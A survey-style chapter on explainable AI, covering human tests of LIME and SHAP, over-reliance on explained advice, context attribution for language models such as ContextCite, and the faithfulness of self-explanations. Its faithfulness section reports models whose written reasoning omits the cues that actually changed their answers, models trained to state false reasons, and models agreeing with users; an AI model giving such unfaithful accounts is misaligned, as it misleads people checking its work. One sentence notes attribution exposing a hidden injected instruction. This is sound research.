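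The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, although it raised accuracy by only about one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness. When a student rated an explanation of a review 5 instead of 4, the estimated change in their chance of a correct prediction was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest relationship is possible, but ratings are not a safe substitute for testing whether explanations help people predict the model's answers.

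This also limits what we can conclude from complaints about explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, the vast majority of participants disliked highlighted words as explanations. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Such a note may well be more pleasant to use, but someone would have to test whether it helps people judge the software.

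### Explanations that make people accept wrong answers

Most people who use a model's output want to decide whether to accept its advice, not to predict what it will say. Many experiments have reported that explanations improve such decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own 87.0%. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it improves their accuracy, even if they understand nothing about the AI.

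Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify beer and book reviews, and chose 50 reviews of each kind so that the model classified 84% correctly. Some participants saw only the model's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as important. In a third task, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of short written arguments the researchers had prepared. The study had 1,626 participants, who earned more for correct answers.

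On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. This rose to 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and to 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights. Adding explanations made no significant difference in any of the three tasks, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting wrong advice like this is called over-reliance, and it is easy to miss in an average. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 2 percentage points on those would cancel out a loss of about 10 points on the other 8.

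Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations of its preferred answer did 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

Few people used the explanations to check the AI. In 409 written accounts of how they had used its help, participants mentioned doing so in 17 and using the explanations to read faster in 29. A reader who skims may miss a complaint at the end of a review that begins with highlighted praise. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by highlighting evidence for both answers, either always or only when the AI was unsure. The second approach made people less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but they didn't make significantly better decisions.

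Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a reason for these results in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the text and the model's prediction and knows how both relate to the truth, because the explanation is calculated from the text and the prediction. An explanation can only help real people by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise miss. People miss little when they judge whether a review is favourable, but they are poor at recognising fake reviews.

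Guo and colleagues compared the two situations by reanalysing data from earlier experiments. In the sentiment tasks, the estimated effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. In the task with fake hotel reviews, highlighting words as an explanation improved accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words improved it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. So most of the benefit didn't depend on which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or trust the AI more, and trusting it would have improved their accuracy in this task. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

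People often need a way to check a model's answer, and an explanation of the model may not give them one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess a language model's verdicts on factual claims. For each of eight claims, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty, or neither, and everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. In every condition, participants named the documents as the most useful source, whether the model was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less.

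These findings about usefulness are based on self-reports, which may not match what actually helped people. The results also depended on the study's design. In a trial run, participants had unlimited time to decide whether claims were true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then set a five-minute limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. In sentiment classification, people have no separate documents to check, only the review itself.

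### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most explanation methods have never been tested in experiments like these. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment". They read the 253 matching papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation method on people.

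The true share is probably higher, because a paper can include a human study without using one of those phrases in its abstract. Bansal and colleagues' abstract mentions "user studies", but "study" wasn't among the search terms, so the search would apparently have missed their experiment with 1,626 people. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would only raise the share to 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which about one in five included a user evaluation. The share depends on which papers are counted, but most offer no evidence from people by either count.

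The 128 studies were often weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Others used students in place of the pilots or doctors who were supposed to benefit. Small samples are a problem too. *XAM* (2025) describes a tool that explains why a model attributes a text to a particular author. Reading the texts for one question took up to ten minutes, so the researchers tested only three people, who made 15 judgements about each of two systems. The study was inconclusive about whether explanations helped people recognise the model's mistakes, as one would expect from so few judgements.

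### Can a program take the place of the participants?

Researchers could test many more explanations if they didn't need human participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained small models to answer the same questions as participants, using the same information. They then compared these models with crowd workers, about 20 for each kind of explanation, on two tasks with tabular data. The first task asked whether raising a feature, such as a person's age, would raise the output of the model being explained. The second asked whether that model's training data contained a particular fault, in which the average age replaced the real ages of some high earners.

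| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would raising the feature raise the output? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Did the training data contain the fault? | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The trained models did far better than people, so their scores don't predict how accurate people will be. But the scores did show which explanation would help people most, which was LIME for the first task and SHAP for the second. Which method is more useful therefore depends on the task. SHAP's failure on the first task also fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that its values are little help in predicting the effect of raising a feature.

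Chen and colleagues also reproduced the order of Hase and Bansal's results on census data, with LIME ahead of Anchors and both ahead of no explanation. This is weaker evidence because their trained models were given an explanation of the same output they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided.

A large language model needs no such training. It can read the examples and explanations in a prompt and predict how the classifier will label a new text. The problem is that it already knows how to classify text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested four language models as simulated participants on tasks such as judging film reviews and identifying people's occupations from their biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts.

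Some simulators received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, yet they predicted more than 70% of the classifier's answers on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would have matched only 50% of them, so the simulators must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably the same texts misled both models, or some of the supposedly correct labels were doubtful.

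Because so much was already predictable, LIME's word weights, written justifications and descriptions of internal concepts brought only small gains for three of the four simulators. The fourth showed a different pattern. On IMDB reviews, the simulators gave the correct label almost every time, whatever the prompt contained, even when the classifier they were supposed to imitate was wrong. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because the simulators couldn't rely on what they already knew.

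Poché and colleagues call this a shortcut and consider it the most likely interpretation of their results, though they haven't shown that the simulators ignore explanations altogether. One way to block the shortcut is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator has to work out what each label means. But an explanation can then score highly just by revealing the name. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a fake explanation that consisted only of the original class name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It beat every real concept-based method they tested, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

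They recommend including a fake explanation like this in any such comparison, using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so they were much weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at classifying the texts without them.

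## How can the answers of large language models be explained?

LIME explains why a classifier chose a label, but a chat assistant writes text, such as a paragraph about several news articles. To find out why it wrote a particular sentence, one can extend LIME's approach by deleting parts of the articles and checking whether the sentence becomes less likely. One can also ask the model for its reasons or, with access to its parameters, measure what happens inside it as it produces the answer.

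### Turning an answer into a number

A local surrogate is a regression, so it needs a number to predict. For generated text, the usual choice is the probability that the model would give exactly the same answer to an altered prompt. To calculate this without generating new text, a program gives the model the altered prompt followed by the original answer, reads the probability of each answer token given everything before it, and multiplies these probabilities.

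An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny for an answer of normal length. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.012. If deleting one sentence from the prompt lowers each token's probability to 0.6, the answer's probability falls to about 0.00004. The answer is now more than 300 times less likely, but its probability has fallen by only about 0.01, which makes the deleted sentence look irrelevant.

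Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore convert the probability p to log-odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

In the example, the log-odds fall from −4.5 to −10.2. Log-odds can be any number, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The bag-of-words classifier's score z is also the log-odds of "positive".

Some companies provide only a model's text, not its probabilities. For these models, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, have the model answer each altered prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original answer. One of their measures, BERTScore, compares the words' vectors, so a paraphrase can still count as similar. The choice of measure affects which parts of the input appear important, and rankings based on the model's probabilities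 clearly differed from those based on similarity.

These methods usually delete whole sentences instead of words. An article has far fewer sentences than words, so this takes fewer runs of the model. Deleting a sentence also tends to leave text that someone could have written, although a later "she" may no longer refer to anyone. A reader who wants to check an answer against its source will probably find a sentence more useful than scattered highlighted words.

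### How ContextCite works

ContextCite is a close relative of LIME. It explains an answer in five steps:

1. Split the text the model was reading, called the context, into sentences.
2. Make a shortened context by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
3. For each shortened context, compute the log-odds of the original answer.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present.
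5. Use each sentence's weight in the linear model as its score.

ContextCite explains a single statement in an answer by using the probability of that statement given the context and the part of the answer before it.

In one example, the language model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 shortened versions of the text to find 98 weights, one for each sentence. With so few results, ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect solutions. ContextCite therefore uses the Lasso, which favours solutions where most weights are zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is often the case. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The results formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Deleting both had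 about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model can describe the results well.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't give more weight to texts that are closer to the original. A typical shortened version of the Antarctica text has about 49 sentences, so the scores describe how the model behaves with half the text missing. As with LIME, a wide neighbourhood helps when a text repeats itself. If two sentences each contain the answer, a quarter of the shortened versions lack both, so each sentence gets roughly half the credit.

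Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to test such scores. The top-k log-probability drop shows how much less likely the answer becomes when the k highest-scoring sentences are missing:

drop = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the top k sentences)

If deleting the top sentence lowers the probability from 0.012 to 0.00004, as above, the log probability drops by about 5.8. This is the same idea as comprehensiveness, but with log probabilities.

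The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests how well the scores predict the effect of new random deletions. The prediction for a shortened context is the sum of the scores of its remaining sentences. If three sentences have scores of 5, 2 and 0, the answer should be more likely when only the first remains than when only the other two remain, because 5 is more than 2 + 0. The measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities, and it equals 1 if both put the shortened contexts in the same order.

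The tests of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. Both measures used in the tests involve deleting sentences, as ContextCite does, so they favour methods of this kind. ContextCite is meant to show only that deleting the high-scoring sentences would change the answer, and the results support this.

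A high score doesn't mean that a sentence supports the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite should still identify the misread sentence, even though nothing in the context supports the statement. The scores can help catch errors. Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers better when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole context. ContextCite can also expose attacks. When researchers hid an instruction in the context to manipulate the answer, that instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

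### From sentences to phrases

To show which part of a sentence mattered, MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores large units such as sentences. It then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores the text again. If an article has 40 sentences of 20 words each and each unit needs ten runs, scoring all 800 words separately would take 8,000 runs. Scoring the 40 sentences takes 400 runs, and splitting the top three into words leaves 97 units, which take another 970, for a total of 1,370.

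C-LIME, one version of MExGen, fits a linear model as LIME does, but changes only a few units of the text at a time. It therefore describes how the language model behaves on texts much closer to the original than those ContextCite uses. In one example, it traced the word "motorway" in a summary to "M54", the name of a road in the article.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their explanations by removing the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. C-LIME did best or tied for best in four of five combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over a version of SHAP for long texts ranged from large (14.7 against 10.7 for one summariser) to slight (31.7 against 30.7 for another).

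Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, who compared highlighted articles shown with their summaries. Significantly more of them chose BERTScore than the model's own probabilities as better at explaining the summaries. They had no significant preference between highlighted sentences and a mixture of sentences and phrases. As the researchers acknowledge, the survey measured how faithful the explanations seemed. In the automatic tests, the model's own probabilities had given the most dependable explanations across different scoring methods. The survey therefore only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that, in some cases, nothing may be lost by having access only to a model's text.

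### Reducing the number of runs

Explaining every answer this way takes a lot of computation for a service that produces millions of them. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do most of the computation in advance. They query a model 20,000 times and train one network to distinguish its real responses from mismatched ones. A second network then learns which sentences of a prompt make a given sentence of the response fit, and it can explain new answers without running the original model. Their text-only version of LIME needed 1,000 runs per prompt, so the new method needs fewer runs in total after 20 prompts. ContextCite uses only 32 runs per prompt, which raises that threshold to 625 prompts, but it needs the model's probabilities.

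To test faithfulness, they had models write short biographies from lists of facts. For each explanation, they ran the model with only the selected facts and then with only the remaining ones. They measured how strongly each new biography implied the sentence they were explaining and subtracted the second result from the first, so a higher score indicates a more faithful explanation.

| How the facts were selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
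|---|---|---|
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The new method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own choice | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME was still slightly more faithful than the method that takes less computation. Rezaee and colleagues' method does better than asking the model only for Llama, though they state the claim without this limit. The comparison is also less certain because the methods could select different numbers of facts, and a longer selection is more likely to contain what the model needs.

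Because the new method learns mainly from ordinary prompts and responses, it may identify sentences that usually go together instead of those that influenced a particular answer. Sometimes it is also unclear which sentence had the most influence. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five". The answer was about a box of cookies. The new method attributed 82% of one sentence in the answer to the request for a childlike explanation. A GPT-4o model attributed none of it to that request and 70% to the question about "half a dozen". The request may explain the sentence's style, while the question may explain its subject.

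*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs in another way. It estimates the effect of deleting each part of a prompt by itself, which normally takes one run per part. The method fades each part out gradually, from fully present (0) to absent (1), and a single backward pass through the network gives the slope of the output for every part at once. These slopes would be enough if the output changed in a straight line. To correct for curvature, the method changes many parts together in random proportions and separates their effects statistically.

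The method relies on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order curvature terms to shrink quickly. If it holds, the number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

however long the prompt is. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of evaluations, whether the prompt has a hundred parts or a hundred thousand. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

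So far, they have tested this only on a one-billion-parameter model and a prompt with 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer. They note that deleting the 12 items one at a time may be faster. The method also needs gradients, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Like any method based on single deletions, it can miss a fact that appears in two articles.

### What deletion cannot show

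All these methods divide credit among parts of the model's input. If the model answers from knowledge stored in its parameters, ContextCite should give every sentence a score near zero. Such scores suggest that the answer didn't come from the articles, but like any attribution over the input, they don't explain how training influenced the answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at length, which also makes their answers harder to explain. If the reasoning repeats a fact from an article, deleting the original sentence but keeping the reasoning may hardly change the final answer, because the fact is still in the reasoning. We therefore have to trace the answer back to the reasoning, and then the reasoning back to the article.

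Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address the first of these tasks, which they call thought attribution. Their method, AT2, uses a network's attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. Some heads indicate much better than others which text the model used. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head focused on the distances of the three field goals, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words. AT2 learns how much weight to give each head by deleting text from training examples. To explain a new answer, it only adds up the heads' attention using these weights. It was about as accurate as methods that make many deletions for every answer, and needed several times less computation.

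Thought attribution can identify which written steps made the answer more likely. It can't show that those steps describe the computation that produced them.

### Why a fluent reason need not be the cause

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it gave its answer. The model's reply, called a self-explanation, needs no special software, is easy to read, and can mention background knowledge that isn't in the prompt.

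A large language model writes an explanation of its answer in the same way as any other text. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it has no separate information about how it reached the answer. This may be too strong, since attention lets later tokens draw on vectors that the network computed for earlier ones. But ordinary training doesn't require the explanation to report those computations accurately. It favours coherent and helpful text, and a model can write a coherent justification for a wrong answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more convincing to people who already hold the same view. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

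Deletion tests can't easily show whether a self-explanation is true, because redundant text, stored knowledge and chance variation can all distort the results. Even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. If another language model writes the altered text, that text may also contain patterns that affect the answer for unrelated reasons.

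They therefore want tests to account for this background variation. For instance, if harmless rewording changes a model's answer in 8% of cases, and deleting the word the model named changes it in 10%, that is poor evidence that the word mattered.

An early experiment partly avoided the problem with stored knowledge by using only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without an accompanying passage. In *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) found the parts of the passage that a model needed and checked whether the keywords the model named came from those parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.69, but the comparison covered just 62 questions, too few to show that either model was better.

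A more direct test is to add a cue that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and didn't mention the pattern. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans used cues such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a cue changed its answer, DeepSeek R1, which is trained to write long reasoning, described the cue's influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model without that training did so 7% of the time.

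These tests leave the question intact and compare the model's reasoning with a cue that the researchers introduced. The reasoning is incomplete if it leaves out the cue, but it may omit other influences even if it mentions the cue. Both studies also used models much older than the leading ones of late 2026.

### Do stated reasons help people predict a model?

An explanation that leaves things out could still help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. A judge saw a question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer an altered version, such as "Do some birds fly?" The judge predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

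When the judges were language models, explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Explanations helped about as much when the answering model reasoned step by step first as when it justified its answer afterwards.

Without explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of one kind of question, worse than guessing between yes and no. The judges could apparently decline to guess, and this probably counted as a failure. If so, some of the improvement in accuracy with explanations may have come from a greater willingness to guess.

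People improved much less. The table shows the results for 28 participants who predicted GPT-4's answers.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. There were 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of altered question, and across these kinds the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 6 points, when the altered question included extra facts, to a loss of 2. Hong and Roth write in their summary that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as model judges, but in their analysis of the human results they call the improvement modest and uneven. The clearest effect was that participants became much more confident in their predictions.

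Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also applied to the altered question, but not when the alteration changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. A persuasive detail could also mislead. One model's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant therefore expected the model to answer that police officers are in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

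The experiment also gives a reason not to replace people with model judges. On questions with two possible answers, the judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time.

### What does looking inside add?

Evidence from inside the network seems more attractive if a model's stated reasons may be false, but a tool that examines the network may reveal only what one could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what can be learned from the network's internals from what can be learned by asking. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by following hidden rules, so they knew the right explanation in every case.

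Each input had ten facts, such as the details of a car someone might buy. The rule was a decision tree that used between one and four of them. The models fell into three equal groups, according to what else they had learned:

- *No explanation*: the model learned only to give the decision.
- *True explanation*: it also learned to state reasons that matched the rule.
- *False explanation*: it learned to state reasons from a different rule, which used none of the same facts.

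A language model acting as investigator saw ten inputs with the decisions of the model under study and tried to work out the rule behind them. A second language model then used the proposed rule to predict the studied model's decisions on 90 new inputs. In some conditions, the investigator also saw the studied model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool. These tools included gradients, RelP (a more elaborate method of the same family), and the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate vectors into words. The others used sparse autoencoders or traced paths of influence through the network.

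The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The 90% margins of error are about 2 points.

| What the investigator saw | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
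| Examples and sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and traced paths | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's reasons were true, asking for them worked best, with a gain of almost 9 points. When they were false, asking did only slightly worse than using the examples alone, presumably because the investigator could check the stated reasons against the ten decisions. RelP helped in all three groups, by 4 to 6 points. The last three tools in the table gave no reliable benefit, although they had access to the network.

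Zhong and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference, based on what determined the score each tool gave to a fact. Whether the rule used the fact accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's. Which fact was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens was detecting that the model had represented a car's colour, for example, whether or not the colour affected the decision.

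They also prove a limit on what internal access can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the output of an internal tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If A is the highest accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows the examples, the stated reasons and the new input. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the stated reasons reveal the whole rule, the tool can add nothing because no uncertainty remains.

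The limit applies only to an ideal investigator. A real one may overlook something in the examples that a tool makes obvious, and so gain more from the tool than the formula allows. Guo and colleagues' proof also covers only ideal decision-makers.

Another result in *Pando* makes the advantage of internal access look smaller. Without looking inside the model, a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three groups, about as often as the investigator with gradients. But the program relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about a model trained in the ordinary way.

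The comparison may also be unfair to questioning. Each stated reason was limited to ten tokens, too few for a rule with several conditions, and the investigator couldn't ask follow-up questions or choose its own test cases. But RelP was more useful when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, its advantage over examples alone grew to about 10 points in the groups with no explanation or a false one. Accuracy also understates how well RelP identified which facts mattered, because the investigator often found the right facts but not the exact thresholds, such as the price above which the decision changed.

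Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the investigation. In 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it added only 1 or 2 points to RelP's accuracy. It combined existing sources of information more effectively but didn't find a new one.

All 720 models were versions of one model with two billion parameters, and the facts behind each decision were stated in the prompt. A large model's reasons may involve knowledge or aims that the prompt doesn't mention. Zhong and colleagues consider their setting easy, so they find it worrying that most of the internal tools failed in it. But *Pando* predates Goodfire's and Anthropic's late-2026 studies of single neurons, and methods that build on those studies might do better.

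## Must accuracy be given up to get an explainable model?

The methods described so far explain an existing model. Another option is to use an inherently interpretable model, so that no separate explanation can misrepresent it. Many people reject this option because they expect such a model to make more mistakes. Whether it makes more mistakes depends on the task and on what counts as interpretable.

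### What exactly is the trade-off?

The claim concerns the best model that remains once people have ruled out those they find too hard to understand. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, write the problem as

minimise c(m) over all models m for which L(m) ≤ ℓ

Here c(m) is the model's error, L(m) measures how hard the model is to interpret, and ℓ is the greatest difficulty people will accept. Solving this problem for every ℓ gives the lowest possible error at each level of difficulty. The price of interpretability is the rise in that error as ℓ falls.

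In one of their examples, a linear model predicts a child's age from rescaled measurements of height and weight. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Their figures imply that the best formula with height alone is 1.27 × height, with an error of 0.42. If L counts the measurements in the formula, reducing L from 2 to 1 raises the error by 0.17.

The loss of accuracy can change if L measures something else. The full formula predicts that the heavier of two equally tall children is younger, which may confuse people. If they reject negative coefficients, their best formula uses height alone, so they must accept the extra 0.17 of error even if they would be happy with two measurements. Bertsimas and colleagues also consider the order in which someone reads a formula. A reader who starts with 2.12 × height has an error of 1.13 after the first term,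 while one who starts with −0.94 × weight has an error of 4.74, worse than using no measurements at all. The first order makes more sense along the way, though both lead to the same formula.

If c(m) is the error on the training data, the price can't be negative, because someone who may choose any model can still choose an interpretable one. On new cases, however, a restriction can reduce the error. Suppose we want to predict a number from 100 independent features, and we know that ten of them account for most of what is predictable. We can fit a linear model to all 100 or only to those ten. In this invented case, noise contributes 1 to the mean squared error, and leaving out the other 90 features adds 0.1. If the features follow bell curves, the expected errors are:

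| Training examples | Training error, 100 features | Training error, 10 features | Error on new cases, 100 features | Error on new cases, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

The larger model always fits the training data better, partly because it fits the noise. With 200 examples, this makes it much worse than the smaller model on new cases. With 1,000 the two do equally well, and with 10,000 the larger one does better. Deep networks don't follow this formula. A network like BERT has also learned a lot from other text before it is trained on the labelled examples, so a shortage of examples hurts it less.

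Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern when they built logical rules into small neural networks. One network predicted people's incomes from census data and another classified DNA sequences. With 70% of the data used for training, correct rules raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points in both cases. With only 30%, they raised it by about 1.4 points. Wrong rules lowered it by 1.4 and 2.0 points even with plenty of data. Nobody can read these networks in full, but the experiments show that restricting a model can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how well the restriction is chosen. Whether making a model interpretable helps or hurts its accuracy has to be tested.

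### From an essay to a chart

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic statement of the trade-off in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), where he argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine many trees. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He had error rates to support the prediction grades, but the interpretability grades were his own judgement.

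In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI, using a chart that many papers and talks have since copied. On its two axes, neural networks are high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees are the other way round. The chart wasn't based on data. As Rudin pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, its axes have no units and it doesn't refer to any dataset. Rudin also considered it unfair to compare a 1984 method for growing decision trees with the latest neural networks, since researchers have improved interpretable models too.

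Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off contentious in *Improving Explanations* and mention the lack of an objective measure of interpretability. They had people rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about signs of smoking. They kept the five features that people understood best out of the ten most predictive, and compared the resulting models with ones that used the five most predictive. They report that accuracy remained high. Counting features would not distinguish the two kinds of model, since both use five, but they haven't yet tested whether people understand the new explanations better.

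### Why Rudin would avoid black boxes

Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equivalent to that model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who relies on it may not know which cases those are.

This is a strong objection to global surrogates, but a simple statement about one prediction can be true even if the model is complicated. An example is the statement that a rating made the classifier call a review positive. Such statements still need to be tested, and the tests can mislead.

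The argument also requires that an accurate interpretable model exists. Here Rudin draws on another idea from Breiman's essay, which observed that very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With 30 features, for example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of these may lead to nearly the same error. The Rashomon set consists of all the models whose error is close to the lowest possible:

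{f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε}

The Rashomon set is the set of models, among all those under consideration, that perform within a tolerated margin of the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model. For example, if there are 1,000 simple models and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the set, the chance that at least one is in it is about 63%. If the set is ten times as large, so that each model has a 1 in 100 chance, it is almost certain to contain at least one.

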